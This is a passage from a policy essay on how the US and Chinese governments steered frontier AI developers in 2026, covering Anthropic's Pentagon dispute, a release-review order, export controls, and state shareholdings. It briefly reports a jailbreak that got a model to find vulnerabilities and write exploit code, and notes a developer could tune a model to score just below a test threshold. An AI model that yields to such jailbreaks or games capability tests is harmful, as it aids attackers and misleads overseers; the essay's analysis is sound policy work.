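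Anthropic made a similar point when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The judges in the majority had a real problem, since a customer can't fully check what a developer has trained a model to do, but the same problem exists with OpenAI and Google. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

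By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to do so, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can still use it in the rest of their business.

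### The terms rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's directive. In July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of this paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The government had blacked out large parts of it.

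OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its new Pentagon deal respected the same two principles Anthropic was defending. But the passages OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes", and the limits on weapons and surveillance refer largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a more explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run its own technical safeguards. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

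Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms overlap more than the quarrel suggests, but they differ in who defines the limits. Anthropic's two bans would have applied even to uses that government lawyers considered legal, while OpenAI's limits mostly change when the law or the policy changes. OpenAI may be better able to enforce its limits, because it runs safeguards that can block a request, whereas Anthropic had only a contract. It's unclear how much OpenAI's safeguards would block in practice, and The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked the company for AI "designed to rarely say no".

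Google and xAI presumably accepted "any lawful use" too, since Hegseth's January order required that language in every contract. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies as replacements. In September it expected to move all its classified work off Claude by October and had begun deploying rival models tuned for military use, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

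### Who should decide about lawful uses

The government argues that voters elect a president to command the armed forces and did not elect Dario Amodei. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier that sells a critical system and then keeps control over how the military may lawfully use it.

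Suppose several missiles are approaching a warship, and its crew has less than a minute to respond. An AI system could choose which to shoot down first, faster than a person could approve each shot. Michael claimed Anthropic had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No navy could accept that arrangement. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, but an overly broad ban written months earlier could cause the same problem.

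The military also has its own evidence about reliability, because it tests each new model before approving it. Anthropic knows more about how Claude tends to fail, so it should warn its customer, but that doesn't clearly entitle it to make the final decision. On the other hand, the Pentagon's main rule on human judgement in autonomous weapons is a department policy that it can rewrite without Congress, and foreign civilians who might die because of a mistake have no vote in American elections.

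A supplier has a stronger case for refusing to support domestic surveillance. Agencies can already buy Americans' location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and have argued that they don't need a warrant to do so. For a long time, the labour needed to study that data limited its use. If an analyst needed an hour to compile one person's profile, profiling 250 million adults would take 125,000 analysts a full year. At 50 cents a person, a model could do the same work for $125 million, which is less than the maximum value of Anthropic's contract. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a practice could become far more intrusive without any change in the law.

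The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, Anthropic's two conditions would have ruled out very little that the Pentagon wanted to do. An official could fairly answer that "mass surveillance" is vague and that the company might interpret it broadly, but "lawful" can be vague too. Government lawyers secretly stretched the word "relevant" to justify the bulk collection of telephone records. A promise to do only what is lawful gives little protection while the government can interpret the law in secret.

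Congress would be a better place to set these limits than a contract. Until it does, a company that declines to sell a surveillance tool is not overriding voters, because the government can still look for another supplier or ask Congress to act. Thayer's distinction partly supports Anthropic, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. The government's argument justified ending the contract, but not trying to drive away the company's other customers.

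The legal publication Lawfare reached a similar view soon after the ban. It agreed that Claude raised some real concerns about the supplier's reliability, but thought Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority.

### The agencies that kept using Claude's successor

While the Pentagon was excluding Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model. On April 7 the company announced that it would provide Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to selected organisations for defensive work. It had already briefed senior officials and later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House staff discussed working together on Mythos.

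Around the same time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. The designation under the 2018 law was then in force. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that government lawyers defended the designation in court in May while officials were still working out how to adopt Mythos against cyber threats. A month later, the Commerce Department temporarily forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

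Different officials may have wanted different things, but the Mythos talks make it hard to believe that the whole government regarded Anthropic as a likely saboteur. The talks also show that Anthropic had something to bargain with. Hegseth could replace Claude with models of similar quality, but in April nobody else offered an obvious substitute for Mythos.

The reports don't explain what the NSA used Mythos for or on what terms. If Anthropic can see no more of that work than it could of the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, it has to trust the NSA, which once collected Americans' telephone records in bulk, to keep its promise about surveillance.

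### How much the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its two limits despite more than nine months of pressure. It won in one court, lost in another, and continued to sell to most of its customers. Its valuation rose during the dispute, although Lin noted that her injunction had been protecting the company since March. A smaller company might not have been able to pay for two lawsuits while its customers hesitated, or might have given in before a judge could act.

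Anthropic's refusal limited only the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Hegseth's remark about other suppliers shows that he knew this. Rivals' willingness to accept "any lawful use" made it much easier for him to punish Anthropic, because the military could buy AI elsewhere. Each rival also had a reason to agree, since it might win the customer Anthropic had lost. This competition to impose the fewest restrictions partly resembles a race in which developers cut back on safety to keep up with rivals.

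If all the leading developers had refused together, Hegseth would have had to compromise, have the Pentagon develop its own model, or try to compel them. A joint veto would be more powerful than one company's, but it would also be less democratic, because a united industry could block uses that the public wanted. Some OpenAI and Google employees tried to create a little of that unity by filing briefs supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, even as their employers competed to replace it.

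The refusal did cause delay. The Pentagon had not finished moving its classified work when the 180 days ran out at the start of September. The refusal also made the dispute public, which gave Congress and voters a chance to object before anyone built the surveillance system that Anthropic feared.

A state-owned developer would not have had even this limited veto. Its engineers could have objected or resigned, as Joseph Rotblat did at Los Alamos, but they would have had no contract to negotiate and little chance to take the models elsewhere. American courts also let the government restrict its own employees' speech more than a private company's. Anthropic could publish its reasons, sue, and make the Pentagon's emails public through the courts. The president could have quickly replaced the head of a government laboratory, and if the work was classified, the public might never have learned what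 the dispute was about.

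## The American government as gatekeeper and possible shareholder in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, American companies decided for themselves when to release their models. Since June, the federal government has had a large say in that decision, although Congress has passed no law granting it that power. Officials gained it through a voluntary review scheme, an export-control order against Anthropic, and requests that other companies then had good reason to accept. OpenAI was also discussing whether to give the government a stake in the company.

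### The executive order of June 2

The Trump administration came to office promising to free AI companies from rules. It began to change course in April, when Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. A draft order in May would have let the government examine powerful models for up to 90 days. Trump postponed a signing ceremony that month because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days.

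*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the responsible agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking skills and a voluntary framework for developers. A model that crosses a set threshold on the tests becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. A company that joins the framework can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The company and officials can choose those partners together, and early access should help the partners protect critical infrastructure.

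The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for another 30, the public release would come 60 days after the company first handed over the model. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that companies that rely on frontier models but don't build them now also depend on the government's timetable.

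The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that gave strong help with biological weapons but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below it.

Trump also specified that nothing in the part of the order on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so the order left officials' power to stop a release unchanged.

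### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers against Anthropic.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable, for general use, has strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern,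 and the government had offered only verbal evidence.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that evidence came from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

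Anthropic has an interest in that result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, who could have checked it. Amazon has mixed interests because it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, but also develops competing models.

In the government's account, the order was a last resort against a stubborn company. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as Lawfare reported. Yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, which is hard to explain if those skills were the reason for the order.

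Other explanations soon circulated. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) mentions a claim that the White House was reacting to Anthropic's decision to give a South Korean telecoms firm a powerful version of the model without asking first. Others saw the order as a continuation of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. According to the law firm Steptoe, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

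When a government gives its reasons in writing, people can tell what it was trying to do, even if it was wrong. Here even a former insider couldn't tell a safety measure from a punishment, and neither could Anthropic's competitors, who had to decide how to behave.

It was also unclear whether export law applied. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a model's answers don't exist until a user asks for them, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that this kind of potential access does not count as a release. The bureau could in principle have put the model weights on its control list, but the category for them was to come from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials rescinded in May 2025. Anthropic complied and negotiated,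 so the legal question stayed open.

On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an order that treated the old ones as a danger to the country.

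Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier and wider access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. In a post that GovConWire quotes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the June 2 order had not required anyone's approval. The technology site Noqta reports that Lutnick's letter also allowed for new controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. If so, Anthropic can keep selling its best models only while officials remain satisfied.

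### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI changed its launch plans without being ordered to. On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, it announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Sam Altman called it "bad news", since the company had been planning an open launch. According to the intelligence firm Stratfor, OpenAI also objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch on July 8.

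Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). If those changes made GPT-5.6 harder to misuse, the government's request did some good. But customers and voters had no way to weigh that benefit against the delay.

OpenAI had little reason to refuse. Launching on schedule would have been legal, but an order had shut down Anthropic's models three days after their launch. Such an order also does much more harm to a company that wants to sell shares, and OpenAI was trying to list on the stock market. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, was also preparing to list, and that the possibility of another shutdown would create uncertainty about the sale.

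### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the argument, and Conner (2026) returned to it in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October. No single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let officials set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early, and decide when the public may have it. The export controls on Anthropic act as a threat to any company that declines to take part.

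Officials did not rely on persuasion alone. After June 12, a company had to assume that it could lose the product if it declined a request. The delays were short, and no company has reported a final refusal, but this risk weakens the administration's case. It can still argue that nobody needs a licence to publish a model.

The government's system is also worse than ordinary licensing in several ways. The Atomic Energy Commission is a useful comparison because Congress tightened the commission's procedures in 1957 after the dispute over the Detroit reactor.

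| | Reactor licences after 1957 | Review of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | An executive order, with export-control law in the background |
| Who decides | Five commissioners, whom the Senate had confirmed | The NSA's director decides which models count, and officials from several agencies negotiate the rest |
| Technical evidence | Safety experts' reports, open to the public | Classified tests |
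| Outsiders' role | A public hearing on every application | None that the government has disclosed |
| Challenge in court | Courts could overturn decisions | The order creates no right that anyone can enforce |

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came only after customers had started to rely on the product. The GPT-5.6 review was at least better timed, because it came before the launch.

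Most of the people who object would still give the government some power. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to pass a law that puts time limits on such restrictions, requires the president to disclose them, and lets courts review them and Congress override them. Members of Congress have introduced two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

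### Sixty pages that nobody may read

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of executive power, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers may have them, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

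In September the two sides reached an agreement about producing documents, but the government then refused to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30 it listed 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

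- a seven-page framework dated July 31
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, naming the trusted partners it had cleared to use a covered model before release

Officials sent the 28 messages on this list between June 25 and September 17, an average of one every three days. The first came five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government was already vetting companies' customers while it was still writing the rules for doing so.

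Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and publishing the names of trusted partners would give hackers a list of targets. The government also says the names come from confidential customer lists. But those reasons don't obviously justify withholding the framework's deadlines, the standard for choosing partners, or the legal basis for any of it. The government could publish how a company applies and what happens if it is turned down without helping anyone attack a power station.

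Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the framework are mostly large ones, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A new company can't prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen. Just Security's analysis of the June order had warned that voluntary rules often serve the industry that accepts them, and suggested looking at how the order would empower companies and the White House together. The interests of large technology companies and the government were beginning to converge. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that these companies were pitching safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts.

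In October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Washington Examiner. Like the framework, the task force places an intelligence official near the centre of the government's AI policy.

### Effects on racing and misuse

Government review could in principle ease the race between companies. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. If every leading developer had to wait the same 30 days, none would fall behind the others by waiting, and each could use the time to fix problems the testers found.

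The delays in 2026 fell well short of that. Anthropic lost 18 days and OpenAI 12, for different reasons and on different terms. Both companies could keep training models and using them internally, so the delays slowed sales more than development. A check that applies only at release may even encourage a company to keep its best model to itself for longer, since internal use needs no approval.

Stratfor warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. Two or three weeks is too short to slow innovation much. A boost to Chinese sales is more plausible, because the June order targeted foreigners. A bank in Frankfurt that had built a service on Fable learned that Washington could switch it off in an evening. The bank could avoid that risk by using a model whose weights it can download and keep, and the best of those are Chinese.

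Government gatekeeping works better against misuse by outsiders, at least in principle. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software helps whoever gets it first. If hospitals, banks and power companies get it a month before everyone else, they can repair many of their weaknesses before attackers can use it to find them. Early testing by a body such as CAISI also gives officials their own evidence, and without that, the government's approval adds little to the company's.

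In the action against Anthropic, however, officials imposed the ban before testing the safeguards. They also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders using it, whose work provided most of the model's public benefit at that stage. If Anthropic's tests were right and Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new, the order weakened defenders for two weeks without hindering attackers. The filter that came out of the talks blocks a behaviour that was probably already low-risk.

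Misuse by the people in control is the larger worry. The NSA defends American government systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and it once collected Americans' telephone records in bulk. Its director now decides which models count as having powerful hacking abilities, and the framework gives the government access to those models before almost anyone else. The order requires confidentiality and limits on use, but those terms may be among the ones the government has withheld. Officials could also abuse their power over trusted partners. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party's national committee early access before an election and refuses the other, or that holds back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, though outsiders would find it hard to tell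 under the present arrangements.

So far, the government's role has probably reduced outside misuse a little, done almost nothing to slow the race, and shifted a great deal of discretion to a few officials. Clear rules that applied equally to every leading developer could reduce misuse further and do more to slow the race, while leaving less to officials' discretion.

### OpenAI's offer of a stake

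In June Trump confirmed that his administration had discussed taking a share of OpenAI, and told reporters that the arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". The Financial Times reported on July 2 that the company had suggested giving the government 5%. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) adds that OpenAI had approached the White House with the idea more than a year earlier, and that the talks were still early. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The government would have paid no cash and held the stake through a new public wealth fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026).

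Altman has suggested that other AI companies follow OpenAI's lead, according to CFR's podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Anthropic has made a similar but less extreme suggestion for spreading the gains from AI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026). In its June 30 commitments to the government, Anthropic offered testing access, staff and computing power, but no shares. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for partly nationalizing the industry and paying dividends to the public.

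The basic case for public shares is fairness. If AI makes a few companies enormously valuable, partly by replacing people's work, many people could lose wages while owning none of the shares that rise. Everyone also bears some of the risk if the technology goes wrong. A public fund would give them part of the gain. That part would be modest at first, since $42.6 billion comes to about $125 for each American. But the fund would grow with the company, and the government would not need to pass a new tax every time profits rose.

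Supporters also hope that shares would give the public a say. A 5% stake would give it little control on its own, since the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. As with Intel and U.S. Steel, any special rights would matter far more than the number of shares. A golden share could let officials veto certain releases but would bring in almost no money, while an ordinary holding in a passive fund could earn money but would give them almost no influence. People who want both should specify which decisions they expect the government to influence.

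Critics doubt that such a deal could be voluntary. Semafor suggests that the offer could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration. The offer became public while GPT-5.6 was waiting for clearance, which came six days later. The timing may be a coincidence, since the talks had begun more than a year before. But a company that needs the government's permission to sell its main product is in a weak position to decide whether to give the government $42.6 billion, and a rival that offers no shares has to wonder if its own review will take longer.

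### What a shareholding does to a regulator

Suppose the government owns 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a stake worth $50 billion. Officials consider a safety rule that would reduce the company's value by 10%, perhaps because it delays each new model by several months. Shareholders would lose $100 billion, including $5 billion lost by the public fund.

The government already has an interest in corporate profits, because it taxes them at 21%. If a company's taxable profits fall by $10 billion, the Treasury loses $2.1 billion. A further 5% interest therefore seems unlikely to corrupt anyone.

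But the tax applies at the same rate to every company, so the Treasury has no reason to care whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google wins a customer, while a fund that owns shares only in OpenAI does. If officials approved OpenAI's next model a month before a rival's, and this raised OpenAI's value by 2%, the public's $50 billion stake would gain $1 billion. Even if the officials never thought about the money, the rival and a court would have good reason to distrust the decision.

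The fund's loss would also be more visible than the accidents a safety rule prevents, which don't make the news because they never happen. Nobody can say exactly how much damage they would have done. If the rule caused a $5 billion fall in a fund that pays dividends to voters, newspapers would report it, and the official who proposed the rule would have to explain the loss.

If every leading developer gave up the same percentage of its shares, as Altman has suggested, officials would lose their financial reason to favour one of them, because a fund holding those shares would gain nothing when one company took customers from another. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that care less about who wins take more precautions, but a small, passive shareholder wouldn't change how much the companies care about winning. The fund would also have an interest in light regulation for the whole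 industry. If it held 5% of three companies worth $1 trillion each, a 10% fall in their value would cost it $15 billion.

The R Street Institute objects that partial stakes share some of the dangers of outright nationalization, and its objection is strongest on this point. Even a minority stake can give a government reason to care about the share price and feel responsible for the company's survival. Investors who expect the government to rescue the company will worry less about risks that could destroy it, much as nuclear companies could worry less once Congress had capped their liability.

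A public fund would avoid most of the favouritism if it held small, equal stakes in all the developers, had no votes, and answered to trustees outside the administration. But it would also give the public no say in how the developers are run, so supporters would have to rely on regulation for that.

### Regulator, customer and owner

The government already reviews frontier models and buys them. If it also owned shares in the companies that make them, a difficult release might go as follows. OpenAI has a new model ready, but government testers find that a skilled user can get past its safeguards, and they think a repair will take three months. The Pentagon has moved its classified work away from Claude and is counting on the new model. The public fund holds $50 billion of OpenAI shares, whose price will fall if the launch is delayed. The testers' superiors can leave the report unchanged and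 simply decide that the risk is acceptable, and most of the people they consult inside the government would be pleased if they did.

The three roles would also make it harder for the company to refuse the government. A developer that turned down the Pentagon would risk losing a customer, as any supplier would, but it would also have to think about its next release review and the reaction of a large shareholder. Anthropic quarrelled with the military in February and lost its two best models in June. The two events may be unconnected, but every other company has to consider that they might be linked.

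A dual veto is of little use when both sides gain from approval. The Atomic Energy Commission had a milder version of this conflict of interest, and Congress took twenty years to separate the agency's roles as promoter and regulator of nuclear power.

Congress could act sooner this time. It could give release decisions to an agency that neither buys models nor holds shares in their developers, require the agency to publish its reasons, and let companies appeal to a court. A public fund could stay passive and spread its holdings. The government's role as a customer would be the hardest to separate from its other roles, because the best evidence about a model's hacking skills comes from classified tests. The agency best able to run those tests also has the most use for a model that passes them.

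## State steering of private developers in China

China's government regulates AI developers, buys from them and owns part of some, but it runs none of the leading ones. Founders and mostly private investors own DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and each company decides how to train and price its models. But the Communist Party controls the ministries, the legislature and the courts, so the state is by far the stronger partner.

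*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) calls China's approach "state-corporate fusion". Companies close to the state can recruit abroad and deal with foreign firms in ways a ministry can't, and the state helps them with money and favourable rules. "Fusion" is too strong for DeepSeek or Moonshot, because officials mostly influence these companies from outside, using separate policy tools.

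### Registering a model

Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China has had to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets out how a company can show that its model follows the state's content rules. Among other tests, the company must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model may also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions, on subjects such as China's history and political system, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

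The 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so DeepSeek can train and test a model internally without registering it. American officials' review of frontier models also excludes internal use, but it tests for hacking skills, while the Chinese standard is mostly about content. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues of a July conference in Shanghai, reports that people close to the regulators describe "safety" as security and control of information, and pay much less attention to biological or chemical misuse. Three more sets of rules followed that month, on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI, according to Zhao, a lawyer.

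### Shares, chips and customers

The Chinese state sometimes buys very small shareholdings that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed entity paid about 2 million yuan for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Another state-backed entity took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. These stakes, like the American government's share in U.S. Steel, matter for the rights they carry rather than their monetary value.

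The state has invested much more money in DeepSeek, though it apparently has much less say there. State investors supplied about 27% (about 28 billion yuan) of the 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) that the company raised in its second funding round, up from 2% in the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. These investors include the telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life. The state has provided about 19% of the money raised over both rounds, but it owns a smaller share of the company because the founder and earlier owners kept their shares.

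The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reports that investors in the first round had to put their capital into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Other companies try to keep the state out altogether. Graylin found that central and local governments both want shares in startups, and that firms planning to expand overseas often resist because foreign customers distrust state ownership.

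Officials also influence access to computing power. Local governments provide some to startups, along with office space and introductions to city leaders, and state-owned companies are building large data centres. The state can also withhold chips. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

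This means of state control is weaker than it looks, because Chinese developers still train most of their frontier models on Nvidia hardware that they access through partners abroad. It may get stronger as domestic chips improve. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) reports that in June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), trained entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese chips.

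The state also steers developers more gently, through procurement. Ministries, state banks and state-owned companies are among the largest potential customers for any Chinese developer, and they favour domestic systems they can run on their own machines. China Mobile and China Telecom already sell cloud services that include DeepSeek's models, so the state now distributes those models as well as regulating and owning shares in the company that makes them.

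### Travel and Party guidance

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets there. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These travel limits protect know-how, but they also make it harder for staff to threaten to leave.

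The Party also has a direct link to companies through its workplace branches. Its rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work, and company law requires the employer to support the branch's activities. Senior leaders also meet founders directly. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to a televised meeting of private entrepreneurs. Founders who learn what the leadership wants in this way may act on it without an order.

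The Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect that May, describes private business as an important part of the socialist market economy, allows capable companies to lead major national research projects, and provides for fair compensation if the state takes their property. It also requires companies and their managers to support the Party's leadership.

### The October 2026 draft export controls

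On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of exports that are banned or need a licence. The commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), took comments until November 15. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before selling or licensing a listed technology abroad, or letting a foreign owner take control of it.

According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all meet the parameter threshold. The ministry explained in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the effect on a company would depend on how it reaches foreign users.

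| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface | No licence needed |
| Has already published the technology | No licence needed |
| Publishes a restricted technology for the first time | Almost automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Easier licensing, if the risk is controllable |
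| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers | Ordinary licence |
| Exports tools that use AI to generate malware | Banned |

The draft is therefore hardest on companies that keep their models closed. Baidu would need a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 for a foreign bank, but the bank could already download Kimi K3.

Officials had considered stricter controls. In July, Reuters reported that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). At the Shanghai conference that month, heads of Chinese laboratories said nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights. The ministry says it consulted the main companies before writing the draft, and the draft's lenient treatment of open models suggests they had some influence.

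Beijing also has strategic reasons to favor open models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, point out that published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to the models and let government and military users run them offline on classified data. But some Chinese scholars want to keep the most sensitive models private. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed registration for basic models, security reviews and export controls for frontier models, and little or no publication of models relevant to national security.

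### Why Beijing steers instead of seizing

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to nationalize its laboratories than Washington does because it already has many ways to influence them. A takeover could also ruin what makes them useful, a problem the essay calls a "paradox of control". Frontier AI depends on young engineers who can work elsewhere, quick changes of direction and paying customers. A laboratory that lost its best researchers to rivals could fall behind even with all the chips the state could give it.

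Money is another reason. Other investors supplied about 81% of DeepSeek's new capital, which the state would have to replace if it took over.

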